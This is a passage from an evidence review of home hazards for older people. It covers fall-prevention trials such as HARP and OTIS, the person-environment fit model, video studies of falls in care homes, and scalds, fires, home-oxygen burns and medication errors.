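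| Time with the therapist | About 4.3 hours | About 1 hour |
| Advice carried out | 91% of changes in use after a year, by participants' own reports | Many recommendations not carried out |
| Comparison group: people who fell | 53% | 56% |
| Comparison group: falls per person-year | 2.3 | About 1.7 |
| Rate ratio for falls | 0.62 | 1.17 |

The most obvious difference between HARP and OTIS is how far the recommended changes were carried through. HARP supplied equipment and found someone to fit it. In OTIS, whether people followed the recommendations depended partly on whether health or social care was to provide them. Many were never carried out, according to the plain-language summary in Cockayne, Pighills and colleagues (2021), *Home environmental assessments and modification delivered by occupational therapists to reduce falls*. This could explain why OTIS found no benefit, but not why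 falls increased, if they really did.

Earlier trials give this explanation some support. *Home hazard modification programs for reducing falls in older adults* (Lektip, Chaovalit and colleagues, 2023) describes a German trial in which a team visited former geriatric clinic patients at home, helped them make the recommended changes and taught them to use the equipment. About three quarters of the households made at least one change, and the visited group had 31% fewer falls. Another trial gave emergency department patients two brochures on home safety. Only 8% of them made their homes safer, compared with 9% of the group that did not get the brochures. A robot that only tells its owner about hazards, such as a loose rug, may be no more effective than a brochure.

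The return visit may matter too. In a trial in Hong Kong, therapists visited people who had already fallen and telephoned them two months later. Significantly fewer people in the visited group had fallen by six months, but by twelve months the difference was no longer significant. Homes and the people living in them change over a year. HARP is the only one of these programmes known to have sent someone back at six months to look for new hazards, though nobody has compared HARP with and without that visit.

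### Does targeting explain the results?

Clemson and colleagues conclude that hazard reduction works when it is aimed at people at higher risk. *Effectiveness of Non-Pharmacological Interventions to Prevent Falls in Older People*, an overview of earlier reviews, reports that Cochrane's 2012 analysis had already found a benefit only for people at greater risk, or only when occupational therapists made the visits. OTIS met both conditions by sending occupational therapists to people whom Cockayne and colleagues described in their plan as being at increased risk, so it should have reduced falls if the 2012 analysis was right.

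The abstract of the 2023 review does not list the trials in each group, but all or nearly all of OTIS must be in the group "not selected" for risk. The high-risk group contains 1,513 people from nine trials. If it included all 1,331 OTIS participants, the other eight trials would have only 182 people between them, but the German trial alone had 360. A small part of OTIS could still be in the high-risk group, because the reviewers divided some trials between the two groups, which together contain fifteen trials although the review had only twelve.

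OTIS does not fit well in that group. *Environmental Interventions for preventing falls in older people living in the community*, Smith and Lord's summary of the Cochrane review, reports that high risk meant a fall in the past year, a recent hospital stay for a fall, poor sight or difficulty with everyday functions. Three quarters of OTIS participants had fallen in the past year. The OTIS comparison group had about 1.7 falls per person-year, close to the 1.85 in Cochrane's high-risk group. OTIS may have been classified this way because it also admitted people who feared falling but had not fallen. HARP had a similar rule, although its participants also had to be using services for older people.

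Leaving OTIS out of the high-risk group may make targeting look more effective than it is. In a rough calculation from the published intervals, weighting each result by its precision, moving OTIS into the high-risk group would change the group's rate ratio from 0.62 to about 0.76, which means about 24% fewer falls instead of 38%. The trials left in the other group would average about 1.00, so targeting would still appear to matter. But the results within the high-risk group would conflict much more, and the review's "high-certainty" rating for this finding would be hard to justify.

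Trial size is another possible explanation. Trials in the high-risk group average 168 people each, while those in the other group average 630. Small trials with disappointing results are less likely to be published, so a set of small trials tends to overstate benefits. The abstract does not report whether this happened here.

Comparisons within a single trial are better evidence, because the same people deliver the same programme to everyone. In a 1999 trial in Sydney by Robert Cumming and colleagues, therapists visited 264 people, recommended changes and telephoned two weeks later. During follow-up, 36% of them fell, compared with 45% of the 266 people who had no visit. Lektip and colleagues note that the visits reduced falls only among the 206 participants who had fallen in the year before the trial.

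OTIS provides weak evidence of the same pattern. The rate ratio was 0.86 (0.50 to 1.47) among the tenth of participants who had been to hospital because of a fall in the previous four months, compared with 1.21 (1.01 to 1.44) among everyone else. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24).

If targeting matters, a fall in the past year is probably too crude a way to choose who gets help. Many OTIS participants had fallen, yet the trial's therapists said some were more capable than their usual patients. Several of the successful trials recruited people with more obvious difficulties, such as patients leaving a geriatric clinic or people in their eighties with severe sight loss. Hazard removal may plausibly help people who can no longer cope safely in their homes, whether or not they have fallen recently. However, these trials were not designed to test that idea, and such patterns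 are easy to find after seeing the results.

### What do the visits change?

Falls may decrease after a home safety visit for reasons other than the removal of hazards. One of the most successful trials, by John Campbell and colleagues in New Zealand in 2005, tested a home safety programme with people aged 75 and over who had severe sight loss. Participants had 41% fewer falls than people who did not receive the programme. But falls away from home decreased about as much as falls at home, and a separate analysis found fewer falls both with and without a hazard involved. Removing hazards at home would not directly prevent falls elsewhere. The therapist's visit may have made people more careful everywhere, in which case a robot that only tidied the floor would not provide the full benefit.

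Other trials changed the home with less attention to the person living there. In Perth, Australia, researchers assessed the homes of 570 older people, installed free safety devices and taught the residents how to deal with hazards. Falls did not decrease significantly compared with a comparison group of 1,167 people. The participants were not selected for a high risk of falling. The comparison was also imperfect because everyone kept a daily calendar of falls, which prompted people in the comparison group to remove hazards as well.

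In a New Zealand trial by Michael Keall and colleagues (2015), builders checked homes against a standard list of hazards that they could repair, with no therapist involved, according to NICE's summary. The trial randomised homes rather than individuals, followed 477 people for 36 months and counted only falls that caused an injury. It therefore provides direct evidence on injuries, where Cochrane's evidence is most limited, but Cochrane's pooled fall rate does not appear to include it. Cochrane's abstract counts 5,830 people in all the hazard-reduction trials and 5,293 in the fall-rate analysis. The difference of 537 equals the combined size of Keall's trial and a small French trial that did not report a usable rate.

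Very few trials have tested a machine. The closest the Cochrane review comes to a home robot is a French study of 96 frail people that combined an automatic bedside light with a remote assistance service. Clemson and colleagues did not pool the trials of such devices because they were too different. Smith and Lord rate most of this evidence as low or very low certainty and report little or no effect on falls.

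There is even less evidence for education without a home visit. In the one trial that Clemson and colleagues found, 130 people in Japan learned about hazards from a model home and then checked their own. The rate ratio was 0.63, but the confidence interval ran from 0.37 to 1.07.

HARP and OTIS remain the most recent large trials on this question. NICE's literature search for its 2024 draft guideline found no trials of environmental measures beyond the 22 in Cochrane's review. In August 2026, Kawai, Okuzu and colleagues called recent results "mixed" in *Preventing Hip (Proximal Femoral) Fractures*, still relying on HARP and OTIS.

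### Is this a good use of therapists' time?

The OTIS team thinks that removing home hazards does not prevent falls, at least among people like those in its trial. On the University of York's *OTIS* page, the team advises against therapist-led home assessment for them and argues that scarce therapists "would be better employed elsewhere".

The team's economic analysis weakly supports this view. According to NICE's summary, the visits cost £18.78 more per person than usual care and led to a loss of 0.0042 quality-adjusted life years, or about a day and a half in full health. The team estimated a less than 30% chance that the visits were good value. But when the researchers included only participants with complete data, the visits appeared both cheaper and more effective than usual care.

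The HARP programme cost $766 per person, and Stark and colleagues estimate that it saved $1,614 in health care. They present the saving as exploratory because they calculated it from participants' own reports of their treatment and national average prices.

NICE gives more weight to the pooled evidence. Its reviewers noted that OTIS's rate ratio of 1.17 was inconsistent with Cochrane's 0.74 and judged the trial unrepresentative of the overall evidence. NICE's *Consultation on updated guideline to assess and prevent falls in older people* proposed that occupational therapists should carry out home hazard assessments, citing evidence and modelling that showed fewer falls when they did. It also acknowledged that some areas might not have enough therapists.

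The final guideline, published in April 2025, is more flexible. NICE tells services to "offer" an assessment with a validated tool and to "consider" having an occupational therapist do it. Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors, reported that the committee accepted physiotherapists and nurses as alternatives after concerns about staff shortages, but still considered occupational therapists the best option.

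The evidence that therapists prevent more falls than other visitors is limited because it comes from comparing different trials. Smith and Lord report a 32% reduction in falls when therapists led the programme and a non-significant 9% reduction when others did, but the trials also differed in whom they recruited. Alison Pighills, a co-author of both OTIS and the Cochrane review, separates the effect of the visitor from that of participants' risk in a set of slides, *A Cochrane Systematic Review*. For people at high risk, the rate ratio was 0.61 for therapist-led visits and 0.62 for all visits. For people outside the high-risk group, it was 1.07 for therapist-led visits. These figures suggest that the effect of a visit depends more on the person's risk of falling than on who makes the visit. But they don't settle the question, because therapists may have led most of the high-risk trials, which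 would leave few others for comparison.

Pighills argues that the visit must be a specific fall-prevention service, not one item in a general home visit. In the slides, a visit counts as "high intensity" if it meets at least three of four conditions: the assessor identifies hazards, uses a validated tool, observes what the person can do and follows up afterwards. OTIS appears to meet this standard, since its therapists used the Westmead tool and planned to watch the resident move around the home, but it did not lead to fewer falls.

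Residents can also overlook hazards in their own homes, which is a reason to send a professional that does not depend on these comparisons. Cochrane's press release gives the example of a ladder that someone has always climbed but that has become dangerous as their balance has declined. A nurse or physiotherapist might notice this just as well as an occupational therapist.

The time could also go to exercise programmes, which Kawai and colleagues consider the best-supported way to prevent falls. They see changes to the home as an addition to exercise for people at high risk. Stark and colleagues agree that exercise is the most effective measure but call adherence to it "dismal", whereas a grab rail remains in place regardless of its owner's motivation.

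The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. According to NICE's *Resource impact summary report* (2025), the recommendation to offer a home assessment covers people who need comprehensive falls management. Pulse reports that this group includes frail people who have fallen in the past year and people whose fall injured them. Many OTIS participants would not qualify, because a fear of falling or one harmless fall was enough to join the trial. A health service could therefore follow NICE's guideline and still take the York team's advice not to send therapists to everyone who has fallen or is afraid of falling.

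## Why does the same hazard harm one person and not another?

The trials suggest that removing hazards helps some people much more than others, and a theory from the 1970s offers a reason. A hazard places a demand on the resident, such as lifting a foot high enough to clear the edge of a rug. A resident who can easily meet the demand comes to no harm, while one who cannot may fall. Researchers use the term "person-environment fit" for the match between a home's demands and a resident's abilities.

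### The competence-press model

The psychologist Kurt Lewin wrote in 1951 that behaviour (B) is a function of the person (P) and the environment (E). M. Powell Lawton, who applied this idea to ageing with Lucille Nahemow in 1973, later refined the formula, according to *Considering Situational Variety in Contextualized Aging Research*:

B = f(P, E, P × E)

The new term, P × E, is an interaction, meaning that the effect of the environment depends on who is in it. A dark staircase, for example, can add a great deal of risk for someone with poor sight and almost none for someone who sees well. If the two influences were only added together, the staircase would add the same risk for everyone.

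Lawton and Nahemow called a person's abilities "competence" and the demands of the surroundings "press". Competence includes physical health, movement, the senses and thinking. *Environmental audit scoring evaluation* explains that when competence and press are in balance, people cope well and small changes in press do little harm. Larger increases or decreases in press cause distress and poorly adapted behaviour, so a home can also demand too little of someone.

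People stop noticing demands after enough exposure to them, according to *Does welfare technology contribute to security, activity, participation and independence*, a Swedish study plan that uses the model. This may be one reason residents overlook hazards in their own homes. People with low capacity are also more sensitive to changes in their surroundings, according to the plan, so a chair in a new place may trouble them more than it would a fitter person.

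The model describes behaviour and mood, so applying it to falls extends it. Extended this way, it implies that a fall happens when the demand on a person exceeds what they can do at that moment. Both demand and ability can change within a day. For example, a hallway is harder to cross in the dark, and a person may be unsteady after taking a sleeping pill.

The model has no unit for press, so nobody can use it to calculate how dangerous a particular rug is. The Housing Enabler, an assessment tool based on the model, partly solves this problem. As *Adaptive Strategies and Person-Environment Fit among Functionally Limited Older Adults* describes, it compares the barriers in a home with the resident's functional limitations and use of mobility devices, then ranks the barriers for that resident. Two people in identical flats can therefore get different rankings. But the tool measures how accessible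 a home is, not how likely its resident is to fall.

### Frail people may meet fewer hazards

*Home environment risk factors for falls in older people* (Lord, Menz and Sherrington, 2006), a review of the evidence, suggests that household hazards may be most dangerous for people with fair balance. People with good mobility can withstand a hazard, and people with poor balance come across fewer hazards because they move around less. This pattern differs from the simplest version of the model, which predicts that hazards do most harm to the frailest people.

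The suggestion makes sense if the risk has two parts:

falls from a hazard per year = encounters per year × chance of a fall at each encounter

As people become frailer, the second number rises but the first number drops. Their product can therefore be highest somewhere in the middle.

Lord and colleagues also report that, in some studies, hazards played a larger part in the falls of vigorous older people than in those of frail ones. They attribute this to exposure as well, since vigorous people had more of these falls away from home. Taking risks or acting on impulse may raise the danger further. The review is twenty years old and claims only that hazards "may" pose the greatest risk to people with fair balance, so this is best treated as a plausible hypothesis. If it is right, a frail person who starts walking more, perhaps after physiotherapy, will meet more hazards, and the home may need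 another check then.

### Do homes with more hazards have more falls?

Population studies have struggled to link the number of hazards in a home to the number of falls. Cohort studies, which record hazards before falls happen, should be better at finding a link than one-off surveys. Romli and colleagues summarise a review by Lori Letts and colleagues in which the cohort studies gave mixed results, and only the high-quality ones found a significant link. In their own earlier research, Romli's team found no association between a home's hazard score and its resident's history of falls.

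Person-environment fit could explain some of these weak results, because an average over many residents can hide a large effect on a few. Suppose everyone in a town would have 0.5 falls a year without a particular hazard, and the hazard doubles that rate for one resident in five but doesn't affect the other four. Residents with the hazard would average 0.6 falls a year, only 20% more than residents without it. A small study could easily miss that difference.

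*Falls in older people receiving home healthcare services*, a Saudi study, linked falls to stairs but found no link to floors, bathrooms, bedrooms or kitchens. It suggests that regular visits from carers may have reduced the danger from lesser hazards. Some of the comparison groups were also very small, so the study could not rule out an effect of objects on the floor or dark pathways.

For *Home Environmental Factors and Functional Ability as Determinants of Falls*, Mehravar, Chehregosha and colleagues (2026) visited 329 people aged 60 and over in Gorgan, Iran, and scored their homes with the HOME FAST checklist. People who had fallen in the past year averaged 6.06 hazards, compared with 4.18 for everyone else. Of the 31 people who scored 9 or more, 58% had fallen, compared with 26% of those with lower scores.

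Even so, the score missed most of the people who fell, since 77 of the 95 scored below the threshold of 9. It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from the home, because many of the questions are about how the resident functions in it. When the researchers put 19 possible predictors into one statistical model, using a walking aid was the strongest risk factor, and good balance and gait were the strongest protection. Using a walking aid is probably more a sign of poor balance than a cause of falls. The paper is inconsistent about hazards. Its results don't include HOME FAST among the twelve predictors that remained in the model, but its discussion treats HOME FAST as one of them.

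The largest recent study, *When home is a dangerous place* (Cartagena-Farías, Fernández and colleagues, 2026), found a clearer link between housing problems and falls. It used two decades of interviews from the English Longitudinal Study of Ageing, with about 5,500 people aged 65 and over in each round. A fall can leave someone unable to maintain their home, so poor housing may be a result of falls rather than a cause. To reduce the risk of mistaking one for the other, the researchers compared the housing problems people reported in one round with the falls they reported in the next, and adjusted for earlier falls, health and difficulty with daily activities.

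People with faulty wiring or plumbing were more likely to fall. Those who said their home was too dark were more likely to have a fall that needed medical treatment. The link with lack of space was weaker (p = 0.056), and general disrepair, cold, damp, leaks and pests showed no significant link. The researchers suggest that faulty plumbing leaves water on the floor and that trailing cables trip people, but they had no data on how the falls happened.

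The paper probably overstates the effect of darkness. It gives an increase of 9.3 percentage points, which matches a calculation for a person whose risk is already 50%, but only about one person in ten had a fall that needed treatment. Starting from 10%, the same coefficient implies a rise to about 15%, or roughly five points. The figure for wiring and plumbing, 10.8 points, hardly changes when recalculated this way, because about a third of people fall. The results also call for some caution because the team tested ten housing problems against two outcomes, and about one of those twenty results would be expected to look significant by chance alone.

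A resident's complaint that a home is too dark partly reflects their eyesight. Under the same lamp, someone with cataracts is more likely to complain than someone without them. Cartagena-Farías and colleagues do not list eyesight among their controls, so poor sight may explain some of the link between these complaints and falls. Similarly, someone who uses a wide walking frame could run short of space in a flat that suits their neighbour. Residents' complaints may predict falls better than an inspector's count of hazards because they reflect how well the home suits the person, although no study here compares the two directly.

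### Does a disordered home work through daily functioning?

Das Gupta, Kelekar and Turner (2023), in *OLDER ADULT FALLS IN THE COMMUNITY*, asked whether hazards cause falls directly or through the resident's physical functioning. They used a national survey of 2,599 Americans aged 65 and over on Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. Their measure of "home disorder" covered flaking paint, pests, broken furniture or lamps, tripping hazards and clutter. They compared each home's disorder in 2018 with falls in 2019.

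The team used mediation analysis, which divides an association into a direct part and an indirect part that passes through a third factor. Here the third factor was difficulty with daily activities, such as bathing or shopping. A disordered home might make these activities harder, and that difficulty might then lead to a fall.

Nearly all of the association between home disorder and falls was direct. Home disorder was directly associated with 11% higher odds of a fall (odds ratio 1.11, 95% interval 1.01 to 1.22), and with only 1% higher odds through daily functioning (1.01, 1.00 to 1.02). A lack of bathroom features such as grab bars or a shower seat did not predict falls, possibly because people tend to install them once they are already unsteady.

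The mediation analysis tests whether a bad home makes people less able. Its result does not count against person-environment fit, because the competence-press model predicts something else, that a bad home does more harm to people who are *already* less able. Testing that would mean comparing the effect of disorder in fit and frail residents, and neither this study nor the Iranian and English studies report such a comparison. Flaking paint and cockroaches cannot trip anyone, so the direct effect may partly reflect poverty, or an illness that stops someone from cleaning.

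### What video shows about the causes of falls

All of these studies relied on people to report their own falls. Yang, Schonnop and colleagues (2013) point out in *Development and validation of a questionnaire for analyzing real-life falls* that most falls have no witness, and that people may prefer to blame an outside cause because it makes them feel less vulnerable. Camera footage avoids the need to rely on these reports.

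*Video capture of the circumstances of falls in elderly people* (Robinovitch, Feldman and colleagues, The Lancet, 2013) analysed recordings of 227 falls by 130 residents in the dining rooms, lounges and hallways of two care homes in British Columbia, Canada.

| Cause of imbalance | Share of falls | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect weight shifting | 41% | 93 |
| Tripping or stumbling | 21% | 48 |
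| Being hit or bumping into something | 11% | 25 |
| Losing the support of an object | 11% | 25 |
| Collapsing | 11% | 24 |
| Slipping | 3% | 6 |

Incorrect weight shifting means that people lose their balance by moving their centre of gravity beyond their feet, for example by leaning too far as they turn. This can happen without a push or a trip. Walking forward was the most common activity at the time of a fall (24%), but 13% of falls happened while the person was standing quietly and 12% while they were sitting down. Clearing the floor would not have prevented many of these falls.

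A larger study from the same research group, *Interactions during falls with environmental objects* (Shishov, Komisar and colleagues, 2024), examined 1,759 falls from standing height by 584 residents. It found the same share of trips, 21% (374 falls). In about half of the trips, the foot caught on level ground or on the person's other foot. The other 190 involved an object or another person, most often a chair, couch or wheelchair (85) or a walking frame (62). Residents need these things, so a tidier room would still contain them. Only 11 falls began at a change in the floor surface, such as the raised edge of a carpet.

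Furniture could help as well as harm. In 51% of the falls, the person was holding something when they lost their balance, and in 31% they reached for an object or braced a hand against one while falling. But 98 falls happened partly because a chair or walking frame gave way or slipped from the person's grasp. A chair in a hallway can therefore be an obstacle or a support, depending on who walks past it and how stable it is.

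### How far the footage applies to private homes

The proportions from care homes probably do not apply to private homes. The residents were much less able than most older people who live independently. Among the 643 falls for which Shishov and colleagues had medical records, 79% involved people with moderate to very severe cognitive impairment. Of all the falls they studied, 13% happened when someone else pushed or pulled the resident, which is hardly a risk for a person who lives alone.

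The buildings differ too. Corridors in a care home probably have few loose rugs, so the 11 falls at floor transitions cannot show that rugs are safe. The cameras did not cover bedrooms or bathrooms, and residents had no access to stairs in the areas filmed. Based on the capture rates Yang and colleagues give for 2010, the recordings included about 29% of all falls at one home and 10% at the other.

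Yang's team summarises two studies in which people living in the community described their own falls. The clearest difference was in slips, which participants blamed for 27% of falls in one study and 25% in the other, compared with 3% of falls captured on video. Trips accounted for 21% and 34%. Wet bathrooms and icy paths could explain the gap in slips, but so could faulty memories.

Some falls at home probably also happen without any hazard, since anyone can lose their balance while turning or sitting down. Even with footage of a fall, it is hard to tell whether an object contributed. Two teams of three trained raters each watched the same 15 falls frame by frame, spending about 20 minutes on each fall. The teams agreed on the type of imbalance in 87% of cases, but on whether clutter had contributed in only 47%, with a kappa of 0.14. A photograph taken before a fall is therefore unlikely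 to be enough to determine the role of clutter.

### One rug, three residents

Suppose three people live in identical flats, each with the same loose rug, curled up at one edge, between the bedroom and the bathroom. HOME FAST would add one point for the rug in every flat. The table estimates the danger more directly by multiplying the number of times each person encounters the rug by the chance of a fall each time. The numbers are invented to show how the calculation works.

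| Resident | Crossings a day | Chance of a fall per crossing | Expected falls a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, aged 68, walks briskly and sees well | 30 | 1 in 200,000 | 0.05 |
| B, aged 79, has fair balance and drags a foot when tired | 20 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.37 |
| C, aged 88, walks a few steps with a frame and a carer's help | 2 | 1 in 4,000 | 0.18 |

The rug is a low risk for A and a high risk for B, so B's rug should be fixed or removed first. C is in the most danger at each crossing but crosses so rarely that C's yearly risk is about half of B's, the pattern Lord and colleagues proposed. A rating would also have to account for how badly each person might be hurt, which could give C the highest rating.

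The residents' order of risk can change even if the rug stays the same. If C begins getting up alone at night and crosses it four more times, C's expected number of falls rises from 0.18 to 0.55 a year, well above B's. The true figure would probably be higher, since C would be walking in the dark without help. A photograph of the rug's curled edge would not show this change, so to rate the rug, an assessor would need to watch each resident walk across it and ask how often they get up at night.

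## What besides falls injures older people at home?

Fires killed 1,955 people aged 65 and over in the United States in 2023, or 33 per million, according to the U.S. Fire Administration's *Older Adult Fire Death Risk (2014-2023)*. The death rate from falls is more than twenty times as high. Harm from medicines, including side effects of medicines taken correctly, sends older adults to emergency departments more than 600,000 times a year, according to the CDC's *Medication Safety Basics* (2024). Falls send them there about five times as often.

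The evidence on preventing these injuries is weaker than the evidence on preventing falls. Clemson and colleagues drew on 22 randomised trials about falls, whereas much of the evidence on stove shut-off devices, cooler tap water and fires among oxygen users comes from interviews, hospital records and cost models. Most home assessment tools also include few or no items on these hazards. HOME FAST has no question about fire, hot water or medicines, and Westmead has only a few entries on such hazards.

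Person-environment fit matters here as much as it does for falls. The table lists ways that four common changes in later life could make each hazard worse. These are inferences from how the injuries happen, not measured risks.

| Hazard | Reduced sensation | Slower escape | Several medicines | Memory loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot water and surfaces | Numb feet do not register heat | Cannot climb out of the bath quickly | Drowsiness delays the reaction | Forgets to test the water |
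| Cooking fires | Does not smell smoke | Cannot reach the door in time | Sedatives deepen sleep | Leaves a pan on the stove |
| Smoking near oxygen | Does not feel a dropped cigarette | Breathlessness slows the person down | Dozes off while smoking | Lights up with the oxygen on |
| Medicine errors | Cannot read the label | Cannot get to a phone for help | More doses to confuse, more interactions | Takes a dose twice |
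| Choking | Does not feel food left in the mouth | Cannot reach a neighbour | Some dry the mouth or cause drowsiness | Eats too fast or forgets to chew |
| Carbon monoxide | Does not hear the alarm | Cannot get outside | Side effects resemble the symptoms | Does not recognise the alarm |
| Heat and cold | Does not feel the temperature change | Cannot easily move to a better room | Some reduce sweating or cause fluid loss | Forgets to drink or misuses the heating |

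### Scalds from taps and baths

Many homes store hot water at 60 °C or above because *Legionella* bacteria can grow in cooler water. Prokopenko, Reed and colleagues (2022) warn in *Preventable Burns from Domestic Tap Water* that water this hot can cause a deep burn in an adult after three seconds and destroy the full thickness of the skin after five. Older people often have less time than this to avoid such burns, because their skin is thinner and they tend to feel heat less and react more slowly (*Short-term and long-term increased mortality in elderly patients with burn injury*).

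Prokopenko and colleagues reviewed the 23 patients admitted to a British burns unit with tap-water scalds between October 2016 and September 2020. Eleven were over 65. Most of the 23 were scalded in the bath, six of them while topping it up from the hot tap. Three slipped into hot water and could not get out, two could not feel the temperature because of paraplegia or nerve damage, and carers hoisted another into a bath that was too hot. In 19 cases, nobody else saw the accident. A camera might not have helped much, because scalding water can look the same as warm water.

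A thermostatic mixing valve adds cold water just before the tap, so the tank can stay hot enough to control *Legionella*. Prokopenko and colleagues cite American and Australian studies in which hospital admissions for scalds fell after governments limited tap temperatures. They also describe a New York rule that capped water heaters at 49 °C in homes built or renovated after 1997. All the later scalds in that study happened in older homes that were exempt. This is limited evidence that the rule worked, since most scalds would happen in older homes anyway if most people lived in them.

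British building rules have set a limit of 48 °C since 2010, but only for new homes. Mixing valves also don't prevent scalds from kettles, pans and hot drinks, and tap water caused only 23 of the 454 scald admissions at the British unit. Hot surfaces such as radiators and heating pads are a separate danger, particularly to someone who has lost feeling in a leg and falls asleep against one.

In *Epidemiological and clinical characteristics of older adults with burns*, Wu, Xi and Xie (2023) studied 2,554 burn patients aged 60 and over who were admitted to a large hospital in Wuhan, China. Flames had burned 42% of them and scalds 41%.

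### Cooking fires and burning clothes

The risk of dying in a fire rises with age. In 2023, Americans aged 65 to 74 were 2.2 times as likely to die in one as the general population, and those aged 85 and over were 3.4 times as likely. The U.S. Fire Administration reports that the fire death rate among all older adults rose 26% over ten years. Its figures include arson, suicide by fire and fires outside the home, as well as accidents at home.

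Cooking fires often start when someone leaves a pan on the heat and goes to another room or falls asleep. Loose sleeves can also catch fire from a burner. Clothing is rarely the first thing to ignite in a kitchen fire, but the fires that start this way account for a much larger share of deaths than of fires, probably because people can't move away from clothes they are wearing.

Dementia can make it harder to prevent a fire and to escape one. *Fire risk and safety for people living with dementia at home* (James and Clark, 2025) describes a common accident in which someone puts a plastic kettle on a gas hob. The person may then fail to smell the smoke, understand the alarm or remember the way out. Some carers lock the door from the outside to stop a relative from getting lost, which could trap them in a fire.

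It is less certain that people with dementia have more fires. According to James and Clark, cohort studies found that people with dementia were more likely to go to hospital with burns, but those studies did not separate fire from hot water, steam and appliances. In studies of fire alone, they were no more likely than others to need hospital admission, and in one they were less likely. One explanation is that many have stopped cooking, or been stopped by their families. Burning clothes did injure people with dementia more often, however. Better figures are hard to get. When James and Clark asked all 43 English fire services for counts of incidents involving dementia, 19 said they did not record the information.

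Smoke alarms are the most familiar precaution against fire. The North Carolina Office of State Fire Marshal (2026) lists the lack of a working alarm as a recurring factor in the state's fatal fires from 2021 to 2025, and the most dangerous hours were late at night and early in the morning. This fits the idea that alarms save people who are asleep, but estimating how many deaths they prevent would also require knowing how many homes without a fatal fire lacked an alarm. An ordinary alarm cannot help a resident who does not understand it or cannot get out. Some models also alert relatives, which requires the resident to learn little or nothing, but some relatives told researchers that they did not want this responsibility.

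A stove shut-off device cuts the gas or electricity after a set time or at a set temperature. James and Clark found eight studies of fire safety and dementia, five of which covered these devices. None was a randomised trial. Six of the eight were qualitative, so they describe people's experiences but cannot show whether the devices prevent fires.

Those experiences were mixed. The devices typically switched the stove off after 30 minutes, which interrupted longer cooking, and one person used an egg timer as a reminder to turn it back on. Some people ate cold meals because of blown fuses, and one device caused a gas leak. Some professionals called the device a "life saver" that let people continue cooking, but most in the same study thought it was used mainly in the homes of people who should no longer use a stove at all.

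People also need to get such a device while they can still learn to use it. Some users with dementia stopped cooking because the stove no longer looked familiar. *Telecaregiving for Dementia* describes a study in which participants abandoned a gas cooker monitor for the same reason and because it had major technical faults. Even a timer that works through the stove's existing knobs requires some support. *New horizons in cooking and mealtime interventions for mild cognitive impairment* summarises a study of 788 people in which 87% relied on professional help because the instructions were poor.

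Replacing a gas stove with an induction hob removes the flame, but this change may also come too late, as the title of a Japanese study, *Introduction of Induction Heating is too late for older residents*, suggests. The study cites official figures showing that stoves caused 2,963 of 21,280 building fires in Japan, more than any other source.

### Smoking near home oxygen

People with severe lung disease often breathe extra oxygen at home through a tube under the nose. Oxygen does not burn, but it makes hair, clothing and plastic catch fire more easily and burn faster. A cigarette brings a flame right where the oxygen comes out. An estimated 15% to 25% of people prescribed oxygen continue to smoke (Fadil, Kennedy and Austin, 2025, *The Danger of Smoking on Home Oxygen*). In *Outcomes of Patients with Burns Associated with Home Oxygen Therapy*, which covers 100 patients with an average age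 of 67, smoking caused 87% of the burns.

*National Estimates and Outcomes for Oxygen Therapy Injuries* (Sheckter, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) estimates that American burn centres admitted 1,088 people with such injuries in 2022. The typical burn covered only 1.5% of the body, yet 6.1% of the patients died in hospital, about twice the average for burn patients. The number of admissions is approximate because many records did not describe the injury, and the team had to use a statistical model for them. The paper's estimate of oxygen's share of burn admissions (3.6%) also falls outside its published interval (2.7% to 2.9%).

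Fire statistics can miss most deaths related to home oxygen fires. In *Statewide Landscape Analysis of Home Oxygen Therapy Related Fires and Burn Injuries*, Klas and Auber (2025) found about ten such deaths a year on one American state's death certificates from 2020 to 2023. The state's fire incident database listed two for the whole period.

A firebreak, or thermal fuse, is a small fitting that stops a fire from travelling along the oxygen tube. *Thermal Fuse Mandate Is Cost-effective* (Sheckter and Coffey, 2024) concludes from a model that requiring firebreaks would be good value for the United States. Real-world evidence is harder to interpret. *Burns Associated with Home Oxygen Therapy* (Warner-Levy, Sheikh and Walsh, 2025) reports 41 oxygen-related burns by August 2024 at a British burns centre where firebreaks have been mandatory since 2005, and another 330 in a national database. The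 researchers suspect that some patients remove the firebreaks or fit them wrongly.

These burns do not show that firebreaks fail, because a firebreak cannot stop a cigarette from setting fire to the end of the tube. Some facial burns would happen even if every firebreak worked. The British total is about 19 recorded burns a year, far fewer per head than the American estimate, but firebreaks may not explain the difference. The two countries may differ in how many people use oxygen at home and how well hospitals record burns, and the British study had no comparison group without firebreaks.

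### Taking the wrong medicine or dose

*Therapeutic Medication Errors in the Non-Healthcare Facility Setting Associated with Hospital Admission* (Nuguri, Kistamgari and colleagues, 2026) covers medicine errors that were reported to American poison centres and led to a hospital stay. The rate among people over 69 rose from 19 per million in 2000 to 55 per million in 2024, and was the highest of any age group throughout. The true rate is higher, since many errors are never reported to a poison centre.

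Across all ages, 96% of the errors happened in a residence. Common mistakes included taking the wrong medicine (17%), taking a dose twice (14%) and taking someone else's medicine (11%). The errors most often involved heart and blood pressure medicines, and a small error with these can be dangerous. About 40% of the cases among people over 69 involved more than one substance, compared with 29% overall. The most common effects were drowsiness, low blood pressure and a slow heartbeat. Any of these can also make a person fall, so some double doses may appear in the statistics only as falls.

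A medicine organiser is a tray with a compartment for each dose, often four a day for a week. People can see whether they have already emptied this morning's compartment. Randomised trials of organisers have had mixed results. Watson, Aldus and colleagues (2016), in *Systematic review of the health and societal effects of medication organisation devices*, found that people took their medicines more reliably in three of eight studies and had better health in three of seven. All the studies in the review had a high risk of bias.

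Cochrane's *Interventions for helping older adults prescribed multiple medications to use and take* covers a wider range of help, including reminders and simpler schedules. In four studies, these practical measures made people 22% more likely to take their medicines as prescribed, though the reviewers rate this evidence as low quality. Combining practical help with education may also reduce emergency visits and hospital admissions by about a third, but six studies that the reviewers could not include in that calculation suggest a smaller effect or none.

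Taking every dose can also cause harm. *The feasibility of determining the effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of medication organisation devices* (Bhattacharya, Aldus and Barton, 2016) describes a British trial for people aged 75 and over who had been missing doses by accident. Participants received either pill organisers or ordinary packaging for eight weeks. Bhattacharya and colleagues concluded that organisers may cause adverse events in such people. According to *Pill organizers could cause adverse effects among elderly* (Medical Xpress, 2016), a university press release, the danger seems to come from switching to an organiser, and people who already use one without trouble should keep it.

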